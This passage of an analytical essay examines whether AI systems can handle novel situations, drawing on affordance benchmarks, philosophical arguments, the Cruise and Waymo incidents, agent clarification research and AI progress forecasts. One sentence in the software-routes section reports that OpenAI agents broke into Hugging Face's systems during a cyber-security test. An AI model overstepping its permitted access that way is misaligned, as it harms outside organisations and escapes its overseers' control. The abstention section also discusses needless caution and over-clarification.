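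All this makes the ranking of the models hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues take Qwen3-32B's lead over GPT-5.2 as evidence that skill at reasoning and skill at finding new uses are separate. The lead could also mean that GPT-5.2 more often proposed a workable use that wasn't the expected one. The ten models include none of the leading models of autumn 2026, so the scores are a weak guide to current systems.

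### Unplanned routes in software

In digital environments, AI agents have found uses and routes that nobody planned. Gizzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which agents learning to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world came to use the objects around them as tools without being taught to. The most serious example so far is from July 2026. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

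Such cases count against the general claim that AI systems can only follow prepared procedures. They are consistent with poor results on physical tasks, because every step of the screwdriver example is easier in software. A program's documentation and error messages describe its properties in text, while the robot has to judge from a camera image whether a coin is rigid enough. A software agent can often test an idea in seconds, undo the result and try again, whereas a robot that strips the head of the screw may have made the problem unsolvable.

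Software agents also start with a much more flexible set of actions. In Sarathy and Scheutz's terms, the subdomain of an agent that can write and run code already includes a huge number of action sequences that no developer listed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote its own programs to predict the guards' patrols in a maze game. Many MacGyver problems for a robot with twenty fixed actions are therefore ordinary, if difficult, planning problems for a coding agent.

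A route that the developers did not plan may still appear in the model's training text. If the agent is adapting a trick from that text to a new setting, its success is weaker evidence that it can handle situations unlike anything in its training.

### The argument that no algorithm can find a truly new use

Some researchers hold that more training cannot close the gap, whatever the benchmarks show. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that finding new uses lies beyond algorithms altogether. Andrea Roli is a computer scientist, and Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman are biologists. Their argument has six steps:

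1. An affordance depends on an agent's goals and abilities as well as on the object. A locked door is an obstacle only to someone who wants to get in.
2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The number of uses need not be infinite, but new goals and situations keep adding to them.
3. One use does not follow from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't deduce from this that its corners will crack coconuts.
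4. An algorithm works by deduction within an ontology, meaning the fixed set of things, properties and relations that its program can represent. It can combine these in new ways but can't add to them.
5. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain, at least implicitly.
6. General intelligence requires the ability to find such uses, so no algorithm can have it.

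They compare an algorithm to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in a vast number of ways, but their shapes determine all of them in advance. Once someone brings sticky tape and a knife, nobody can say any longer what counts as a piece or a join. They argue that statistical learning doesn't remove this limit, because a program that gets better at estimating how well engine blocks hold down paper will never discover that they can also crack coconuts.

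They argue that a robot body doesn't help either. A robot that moves at random may bump into the engine block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it can't tell that hardness and sharpness matter for opening a coconut, while the block's slide to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks.

The third step is true but doesn't prove enough, because an agent doesn't have to deduce one use from another if it can deduce both from the object's properties. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could find the coconut solution if it had the facts that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, and a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners. None of these is about using engine blocks to crack coconuts. Levihn and Christensen's method also partly answers the question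 of how a robot could know what to look for, because it starts from the failed action and derives the properties that would make it work. But somebody had to supply the mapping from actions to properties, and a list of properties can be as incomplete as a list of uses.

The fourth step is harder to defend for systems that learn. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one participant asked why anyone would need to define a list of uses for a system that learns from data. Roli and colleagues had already addressed this objection. They argued that the designers of a learning system still fix its ontology implicitly through the algorithm, the variables in the data and the score that training maximises.

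This reply changes the meaning of "predefined". A conventional planner has a fixed list of uses, and it will never use a coin as a screwdriver if its rules allow only tools. A language model can produce any sequence of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and one of them describes cracking a coconut on the corner of an engine block. This set includes every use that anyone could describe in 20 tokens. In a sense the designers fixed it in advance, but they did not list the uses in it. A general language can also define new words from old ones, so a gap in the vocabulary need not be permanent.

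The remaining difficulty is finding the useful sentence among 10⁹⁴, which is a matter of degree. A system may search well or badly, and training may improve it. The coconut robot's lack of feedback is an obstacle to this search, which is consistent with the poor results of models that had to ask for descriptions in CreativityBench. But people face this obstacle too, and experiments can measure how well people and machines overcome it.

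Roli and colleagues could answer that describing a use in existing words only recombines Lego bricks. Most human improvisation would also fail that standard. The Apollo 13 repair combined familiar objects with familiar properties, and so does their own example of jury-rigging, in which someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork wrapped in a waxed rag and holds it in place with duct tape. If these repairs count as truly new, Roli and colleagues have to explain why the same combinations would not count when a machine proposes them.

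Their explanation is that organisms differ from machines in kind. A living thing continually builds and maintains itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it has goals of its own. They claim that an algorithm has no goals and that its outputs depend only on its inputs, not on its history. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) restates the case for this difference. The claim about history is weak. As another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, a language model's weights preserve the results of its training, and its context preserves recent events. Two robots with the same program will behave differently at the same lift if only one of them has learned about the badge.

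The claim about goals may be right, but it is more relevant to general intelligence than to improvisation. The hospital gave the robot its goal, and the trolley can keep the medicine cold even if the robot wants nothing.

Other critics of AI agree that machines lack something but think they could acquire it. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* proposes that tiny numerical errors, amplified inside a network, make its behaviour impossible to repeat exactly, and that this might be a basis for genuinely new behaviour. Unrepeatable noise could lead an agent to consider unusual candidates, such as the coin, but the agent would be like the fly at the window unless it also worked out whether the coin fits the slot.

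In *Artificial intelligence* (July 2026), Roli, Succi and Kauffman extended the argument to language models. They accept that the outputs can be surprising, but maintain that what matters is whether the set of possible outputs could have been stated beforehand. They say it could have been for a language model, but not for the evolution of life.

Put this way, the claim is hard to test. If a household robot cracked a coconut on an engine block without ever having encountered the idea, Roli and colleagues could say that the solution was implicit in its ontology and so not truly new. They could say the same about any other success. In their 2022 paper, they acknowledge the serious objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by its behaviour. They answer that their account explains more about living things. That may be a good reason to prefer it in biology,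 but the argument cannot establish a capability gap if no performance could count as evidence against it.

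## Choosing to act, stop or ask when the odds are unknown

Once the hospital robot has found a way to keep the medicine cold, it still has to choose between waiting at the lift, driving to the east wing and calling the pharmacy. With records of 500 earlier breakdowns, it could work out how often a repair takes less than ten minutes. Economists call a choice with known probabilities a decision under risk. If the lift has never broken down before, the robot can list what may happen but has no sound basis for assigning probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. The robot's list may also be incomplete. For example, the technician may be about to switch off the east lift as well. If the robot's model doesn't include that possibility, the robot can't assign it a probability at all.

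### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a driverless car reaches a dead traffic light. It can go on, stop until the power returns, or ask a remote operator whether to proceed. The table gives each result an invented value on a common scale.

| Choice | Other drivers yield | Other drivers do not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Go on | 10 | −100 |
| Stop | −20 | −20 |
| Ask | −5 | −5 |

The expected value of a choice is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that others yield, going on is worth

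10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

Going on is better than stopping when p is above 80/110, or about 73 per cent, and better than asking when p is above 95/110, or about 86 per cent. At 80 per cent, going on is worth −12, so the car should ask. The calculation assumes that the car has a probability to use and that gains offset losses, so that ten smooth crossings make up for one crash.

Sometimes a rough range is enough to decide. A car that can only estimate that p is between 90 and 99 per cent should go on, because the whole range is above both thresholds. If the range is 50 to 95 per cent, expected value doesn't determine what the car should do.

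Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. Here that is asking, whose worst result is −5, compared with −20 for stopping and −100 for acting. Its weakness is that it gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one. Without an operator to ask, a car using maximin would never cross a dead traffic light, even if other drivers yielded 9,999 times in 10,000. It would also never leave the depot, since any trip could end in a crash.

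An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If others yield, the best result is 10, so going on has a regret of 0, stopping 30 and asking 15. If they don't, the best result is −5, so going on has a regret of 95, stopping 15 and asking 0. The largest regret is 95 for going on, 30 for stopping and 15 for asking, so the rule again picks asking.

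The two rules can disagree. Suppose traffic is so slow that a driver who fails to yield causes only some hard braking, worth −25, and no operator is available. Stopping is still the maximin choice, because its worst result is −20. But the minimax regret choice is to go on, because the largest possible regret is 5, compared with 30 for stopping. Minimax regret works only if differences between values are meaningful, whereas maximin requires only a ranking of the results.

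If many cars ask at once and the wait lowers the value of asking to −30, stopping is better than asking no matter what other drivers do. Under both maximin and minimax regret, the car should now stop. Under expected value, it should go on if the probability is above 73 per cent and stop if it is below. A car that keeps to its original decision to ask will therefore still be waiting in the junction long after stopping has become the better cautious option.

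Each rule also assumes that the table is complete. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed this limit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. Looking before leaping works in what he called a small world, where one can list every relevant state and the consequence of each choice in it. He thought it absurd to apply the method to life as a whole, since even a picnic or a game of chess has too many possibilities to list. The traffic-light table describes a small world, and a correct calculation from it can lead to a bad decision if the real street is in a state that the table omits.

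### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped, then drove forward with her underneath.

Cruise's designers had foreseen that their cars would be in collisions. According to the company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose a response based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software could choose wrongly when a person was low on the ground in front of the car.

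According to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) later released, the car had wrongly registered a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that lane as a place to stop. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, before wheel slip made it stop again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

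If the impact really had been from the side, waiting for them would only have blocked a lane for a short time. If somebody was underneath, moving was disastrous. Maximin and minimax regret both favour waiting here, and so does expected value unless the chance of somebody being underneath is tiny. But no rule can be applied to a possibility that the software has excluded.

Cruise's designers only had to allow for the car being wrong, just after a collision, about where the person was. They didn't have to foresee the whole scenario, which Koopman reports that Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical". Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote help in such cases, and suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have led the designers to favour moving.

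The first impact is weaker evidence against the car. Almost five seconds before it, the car had predicted paths for the other vehicle and the pedestrian consistent with a collision between them. It checked whether either path conflicted with its own, but not whether the two might collide with each other. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, but concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also concludes that an alert driver would not have driven on afterwards without investigating.

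Cruise paused its driverless fleet and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had stopped operating.

### Waymo, December 2025

Waymo's cars erred in the other direction. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city.

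Waymo had foreseen dead traffic lights. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) dates this rule to the company's early deployment and says it worked in smaller power cuts.

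For the first five hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A small shortfall in capacity can make a queue like this grow quickly. If operators can answer 20 requests a minute and 22 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute. After 50 minutes, a new request waits five minutes behind 100 others. Each waiting car also slows the traffic around it, which may lead other cars to ask for help.

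According to Waymo's own figures, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company also reports that 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because many of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

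The delay affected people who had no part in the decision. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's emergency department said its dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. At a later hearing, described in SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo apologised and agreed that the city's first responders had to move its disabled cars too often.

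Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so that its staff can react sooner. As with any alarm threshold, reducing the delay means accepting more false alarms. Waymo can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives each car better grounds for proceeding and reduces the number that ask operators for help. The original design covered dead lights but not hundreds of cars needing the same operators at once.

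### Simulating rare cases

Both companies made these changes after the event. Developers use simulation to try to find rare cases before they happen on the road. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 5 to 39 per cent chance of encountering such a case in five million miles, and would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance.

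Simulators let engineers test driving software without the uneventful miles. Engineers start with a recorded or invented scene, vary details such as speeds, positions and lighting, and run the software on each version. In 2024, Carscoops' *AI Can't Think On Its Feet As Weird Situations Stump Self-Driving Cars* described scenes drawn from moments when a human operator had to take over and from whatever developers could think of in advance. Koopman objected in the same article that "the entire machine learning approach is reactive to things that went wrong".

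World models that generate video can supply scenes nobody has filmed, but a person or program still has to choose which scenes to generate. If a simulator varies ten features of a street, with five settings for each, it can produce nearly ten million scenes. If none of those features is a person under the car, none of the scenes will contain one. A program can search for settings that make the car fail instead of trying every combination, but it is still limited to the same ten features. Similarly, a million simulations of one car at a dead traffic light would never reveal Waymo's queue, because that would take hundreds of simulated cars sharing a limited number of simulated operators.

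Cruise used extensive simulation to find out when its software would repeat the mistake, but only after its engineers had learned from the crash what to look for. More experience on the road hasn't removed the problem either. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, yet the company still called the power cut a novel challenge. Its remedies are largely specific to dead traffic lights, so they give little protection against other unforeseen combinations of circumstances.

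### When language-model agents ask

Like the car, a language-model agent that books travel or edits files can go ahead on its best guess, decline, or ask the user. Asking a question takes some of the user's time, and its value depends partly on when the agent asks.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that an answer can help only with work that the agent hasn't yet based on a wrong assumption. If C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information, the value of the answer is at most (1 − C) times its value at the start. For example, if 60 per cent of the actions depended on that information, the answer has at most 40 per cent of its original value.

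They tested this by removing a piece of information from each task and supplying it later, whether or not the agent asked. For short tasks with software tools, the table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
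| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that doesn't know what it is supposed to produce has to ask almost at once. It can wait longer to ask about a missing data source, perhaps because it can find some of the information by exploring. The samples are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each type of information. Late information about the goal made almost no difference, and in a set of code repairs, supplying a missing rule when 90 per cent of the task was done still raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none is therefore too broad.

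When left to decide for themselves, the models asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through, and Claude asked its first halfway through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but that label is debatable because every task lacked some information, although an agent could still succeed at some of them without it.

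Failure to recognise ambiguity explains only part of this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often label a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification or refused when told to answer it. Claude models asked most often. Similarly, a warning in ToolMaze made Gemini 3.1 Pro catch many faulty replies that it otherwise let through.

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so a fair test must also penalise needless caution. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradictory record. An agent scores only if it gets both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts with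 probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 per cent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. A model that got each half of a pair right 77 per cent of the time, independently, would score about the same as Gemini. Liu and colleagues found that skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, and concluded that better task-solving alone won't close the gap. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the leading models released since, and each model attempted each task only once. Without scores from people on the same tasks, the results don't establish a capability gap.

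Some agents acted first and abstained afterwards. For example, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure would cancel the ticket, discover that no suitable seat was available, and report that it couldn't complete the request, leaving the traveller without a flight. An agent can avoid this without estimating the odds of finding a seat. Searching before cancelling takes a few seconds and leaves the old booking intact, so it is the better order whether or not a seat is available.

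*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom asked when an instruction was ambiguous, and that speakers often seemed to be vague on purpose to save time. When people did ask, they usually acted first and then checked that they had done the right thing. Language models did not follow this pattern, although those trained to reason at length asked more often than others. Acting first is sensible when the action is easy to reverse, such as moving a block, but not when it is hard to reverse, such as cancelling the only ticket.

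*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain better when training rewards efficient reasoning. Its definition of abstention is broader than that of Liu and colleagues, because it includes answering each possible meaning of an ambiguous question. That works well in text, where a model can give one answer for fiscal quarters and another for calendar quarters. An agent that has to cancel one of two bookings can't cover both meanings, so it has to ask which one the user meant.

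## Whether these gaps will limit further AI progress

The argument that trouble with unfamiliar situations will limit AI has three premises:

1. Valuable work is full of unfamiliar situations.
2. AI systems handle such situations poorly.
3. More scale and training of the present kind will not fix this.

If all three are true, people will have to keep doing much of the most valuable work for as long as developers use current methods. AI could still progress rapidly on routine work, and this conclusion does not cover what new methods could do.

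### How much valuable work is unfamiliar

Nobody appears to have measured how much of people's work is unfamiliar to AI systems, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a test of digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineer and nurse. Expert graders judged a leading AI system's work to be at least as good as a person's 47.6 per cent of the time.

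However, the test used precisely specified tasks. A nurse on a ward has to notice that a patient has gone quiet and decide that this needs attention before anyone can specify a task. The test therefore supports the claim that AI systems can do much professional work once somebody has defined it, but doesn't show how much of professional work consists of defining tasks.

Rare situations can also have large effects. A single power cut led Waymo to suspend its service in San Francisco. By contrast, a firm that uses AI to draft letters can tolerate one odd letter in a thousand, because a person can rewrite it. The premise is strongest for work in which a single failure does serious harm and nobody can intervene in time.

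The amount of unfamiliar work also changes, since further training makes some situations familiar while the world keeps producing others.

### How poorly systems cope

Current systems handle some unfamiliar situations well and others poorly. With its usual memory system, GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did, but the models tested in ToolMaze usually failed to recover from faults that produced no error message.

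Research is a useful test because its questions should be new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the agents had more difficulty deciding what to do and interpreting the results than carrying out experiments.

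In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of AI models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

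Both tasks require judgement, which is different from coping with novelty, since even a familiar question may have no checkable answer. But designing a useful evaluation does involve anticipation, because the designer has to think of a weakness nobody has asked about.

The OECD has tried to put evidence about many abilities on comparable scales. Its nine AI capability indicators run from level 1, for problems that AI has solved, to level 5, for performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A rating is the highest level at which the best systems are robust and reliable. In November 2024, the OECD put language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. It put problem solving, social interaction, physical manipulation, robotic intelligence and metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning and knowing how far to trust it) at level 2.

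Where no suitable test existed, the OECD relied on expert judgement. Some scales compare AI systems with average people, and others compare them with experts. The ratings are two years old, so they are more useful as a list of abilities to measure than as evidence about current systems.

### The case against present methods

Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026), LeCun contrasted "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy" with systems that understand the real world when he spoke in Seoul in October 2026. As evidence, he said that no robot can match what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself in all conditions, although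 teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. He accepted that language models are very good at coding and mathematics, but said most information in the real world is far less predictable than language.

LeCun also compares the amounts of data that models and children receive, in a calculation from IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, this comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

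16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The calculation shows that the supply of text is limited, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. Two successive views of the same room are almost identical, so most of the child's 115 terabytes is repetition. People blind from birth also reach human-level intelligence without visual data. They still have touch and hearing, and they can act on the world and feel the result, so LeCun could still be right that text is not enough. But developers already train large models on images and video too, so an argument against training on text alone doesn't apply to all current models.

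The case that these gaps will limit progress is more convincing for physical work. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug. A robot has to deal with the shape of its surroundings, the motion of its hand and the contact with the cup, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word. This is a reason to expect robots to improve slowly at improvising with objects, but it has little bearing on a software agent that has to find another way to book a flight.

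### The case for continued progress

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, agrees that current systems lack important abilities but expects researchers to develop them soon. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency as unsolved problems. In October, he said he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year. Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer".

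Hassabis sets a high standard for general intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposal to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that passed would have gone about as far beyond its training data as any person ever has. Hassabis therefore accepts that there are gaps today but not that they will last. His predicted dates are weak evidence, though, since he was still estimating five to ten years in December 2025.

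Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. That period ends in January 2028.

Optimism about present methods rests largely on past trends. Hobbs and colleagues report that models have improved predictably as developers increased their size, training data and computing power. The computing power used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity supply may start to limit it. Better methods also halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

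Hobbs and colleagues caution that these trends describe the past and don't guarantee further useful gains. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to a correct answer. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. The gains seem to carry over to other subjects less well than those from earlier kinds of training. Rewarding a hospital robot for improvising well is difficult if nobody can say in advance what good improvisation would look like.

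### A new architecture or more work

Someone who says present methods won't close a gap may mean that AI needs a new architecture (a different basic design for the model), or that developers need to put more work into the existing design, for example by creating new training tasks or better memory software.

Experiments can help distinguish these claims. If a gap closes when developers change only the harness, the model's architecture was not the obstacle. For example, Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different memory system. Newer language models also solve many disguised planning problems of a kind that earlier models almost always failed.

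A weakness that persists on unfamiliar tasks however much developers extend the training would be evidence that a new architecture is needed. Continual learning is perhaps the best candidate for such a weakness. Hobbs and colleagues note that people usually have to start and direct any process that changes a model's weights, so a deployed system seldom builds up skills by itself. But a system with a very large context, good notes and frequent automatic retraining might come close enough to continual learning for most purposes.

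The small gains from larger models on CreativityBench might also point to a limit in the design, but they are weaker evidence because some of the test's expected answers are debatable.

Even if AI needs a new architecture, the delay may be short. LeCun is trying to build one, and if he succeeds, the limits of language models will have been only a temporary obstacle.

Improving the existing design may also be slow. If each kind of unfamiliar situation needs its own training, developers will never finish, because new kinds keep appearing. A lasting solution would have to improve how systems respond to situations that nobody prepared them for.

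### How a gap can cap gains without stopping them

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and two of those hours need an ability that AI systems lack. If a system does the other eight hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 hours, so the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work needs the missing ability and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

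1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole. With f = 0.2, the job can never become more than 5 times faster, because a person still needs two of the original ten hours.

Below that cap, better AI still helps, but by less and less. If the system does its share 100 times faster instead of 10, the overall speed-up rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. Reducing the part that needs a person helps more. If that part falls from 20 to 10 per cent of the job, a system that does the rest ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, which is above the previous cap of 5.

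The formula assumes that somebody knows which two hours need a person. A system that fails to detect an unfamiliar situation won't hand it over, so a person may have to check everything. If checking the other eight hours' work takes 15 per cent of the original time, it adds 1.2 hours. The job then takes 4 hours, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.5. Poor detection of novelty can therefore reduce the value of AI even on work that it does well.

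Employers can also reorganise the work so that a person does only the difficult two hours of each job, while AI systems do the rest in parallel. She can then get through five jobs in ten hours, five times her previous output, although each job still takes at least 2.8 hours. Employers might also redesign the surroundings to produce fewer surprises, as warehouse operators do for robots.

### Four scenarios to 2030

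Hobbs and colleagues described four scenarios for AI in 2030. They assigned no probabilities and concluded that the evidence did not rule out any of them. The table shows the level that AI systems would reach in each scenario on four of the OECD's indicators. It also shows how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the best systems would complete more than half the time.

| Scenario | Software task | Problem solving | Metacognition | Knowledge, learning and memory | Robotic intelligence |
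|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | 24 days | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Progress stalls if present methods reach hard limits and nothing replaces them. Hobbs and colleagues compare such a stall to the speed of airliners, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Progress slows if researchers use up the easiest discoveries, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s. It accelerates if new breakthroughs add to present trends and AI systems increasingly contribute to building their successors.

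In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems advance as much between 2025 and 2030 as they did in the previous five years. They can complete many month-long professional projects on a computer, but they are still weak at continual learning and at handling complex real-world situations. They make up for weak continual learning with large contexts, databases of key facts and regular automatic retraining. This scenario is relevant to the three-premise argument because progress remains rapid even though the gaps persist.

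Hobbs and colleagues also consider a less favourable version, "Forgetful AI", in which these substitutes for continual learning fail. Knowledge, learning and memory stay at level 3. Problem solving reaches only level 3 instead of 4, and social interaction only level 2 instead of 3, because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. Systems can still carry out long tasks and produce creative work, but they tend to fail when a task requires them to learn and retain something that was not in their training data. The hospital robot in this version could plan an evening's deliveries but forget by morning that the east lift needs a badge.

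The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected outcomes between the slowing and continuing scenarios, but with low confidence. The analysis uses information only up to October 2025, so it includes none of the results from 2026.

### Task horizons

The software figures in these scenarios are time horizons, a measure that METR developed. METR times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

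METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its tests include enough tasks that are too hard for the model. If the longest tasks take people 20 hours and a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon could be 30 hours or 300. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

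*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks that leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

A 40-hour working week is ten times the 4 hours in the OECD's stalled scenario and close to the two days in its slowing scenario, which seem to be 24-hour days. The stalled figure is twice the horizon at the time, so the horizon started at 2 hours. Doubling every seven months from October 2025 to mid-2030 gives about eight doublings, or 512 hours. That is 21 days of 24 hours or 64 working days of eight hours, and the first is much closer to the OECD's figure of 24 days for continued progress.

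In late 2026, AI systems nearly reached the slowing scenario's level for 2030 on this measure. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks. Progress could still stall, but at a much higher level than Hobbs and colleagues assumed.

### Success on real work

AI agents perform worse in ordinary use than METR's horizons suggest. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. A model with a horizon of a working week should succeed well over half the time on tasks this short.

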